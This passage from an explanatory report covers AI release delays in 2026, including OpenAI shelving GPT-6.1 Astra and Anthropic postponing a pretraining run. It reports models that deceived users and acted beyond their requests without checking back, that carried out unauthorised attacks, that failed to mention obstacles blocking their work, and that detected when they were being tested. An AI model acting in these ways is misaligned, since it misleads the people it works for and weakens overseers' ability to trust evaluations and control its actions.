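OpenAI's delays in 2026 came from a different worry, about how its models behaved. In August, shortly after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and others, it slowed the release of its new Astra model because of what it called "critical" cybersecurity abilities, TechSpot reported. It also paused its largest training run without saying when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

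Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was highly deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, where such behaviour would do the most damage (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

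OpenAI had the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready in November. The company had said that it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults. The delay was so short because the company could keep the base model and needed to change only the later training. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes this plan as a cause for concern, since outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it will correct the faults without letting its internal models cause more incidents.

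The November model seems to have behaved somewhat better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and scored about the same on most other tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. These results compare it with the September model, not the one OpenAI shelved, so they don't show how much of the fault the extra weeks removed. OpenAI's testers also found more signs that the model detected when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to trust.

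The gain in capability was modest. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and GPT-6.2 Astra about 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take roughly four months, and this one took about two. But Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached the same level in the same month, so the shelving is unlikely to have caused the extra speed.

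While OpenAI held the model back, the public was still using another model with safety problems. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI announced its decision, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic rather than wait, and Jackson fears that companies further behind will ignore safety problems to take advantage of a rival's delay. Jackson thinks OpenAI decided correctly and that a government should be making such decisions.

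OpenAI's position has moved since 2025, when it said it had been too cautious with GPT-2. In a 2026 policy statement, it called for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop, and it cited a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Amodei postponed Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Unlike the other cases, this one involves no finished model to hold back. Nobody can yet say how large a step the eventual release will be, since the run is not due to start until January 2027 and any release would come later. Anthropic's computing power can build up in the meantime. If it grew by 180% a year, the rate the AI Futures Project uses, a run that started six weeks late could use about 13% more computing power than one that started on time.

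Whether the delay improves readiness depends on what Anthropic's researchers do during those weeks. They have Mythos and its successors to study, which meets Amodei's condition for a useful pause. Their task is more like Anthropic's work on Fable 5's safeguards than like repairing open-source software, because the company's own staff can do it without waiting for volunteers.
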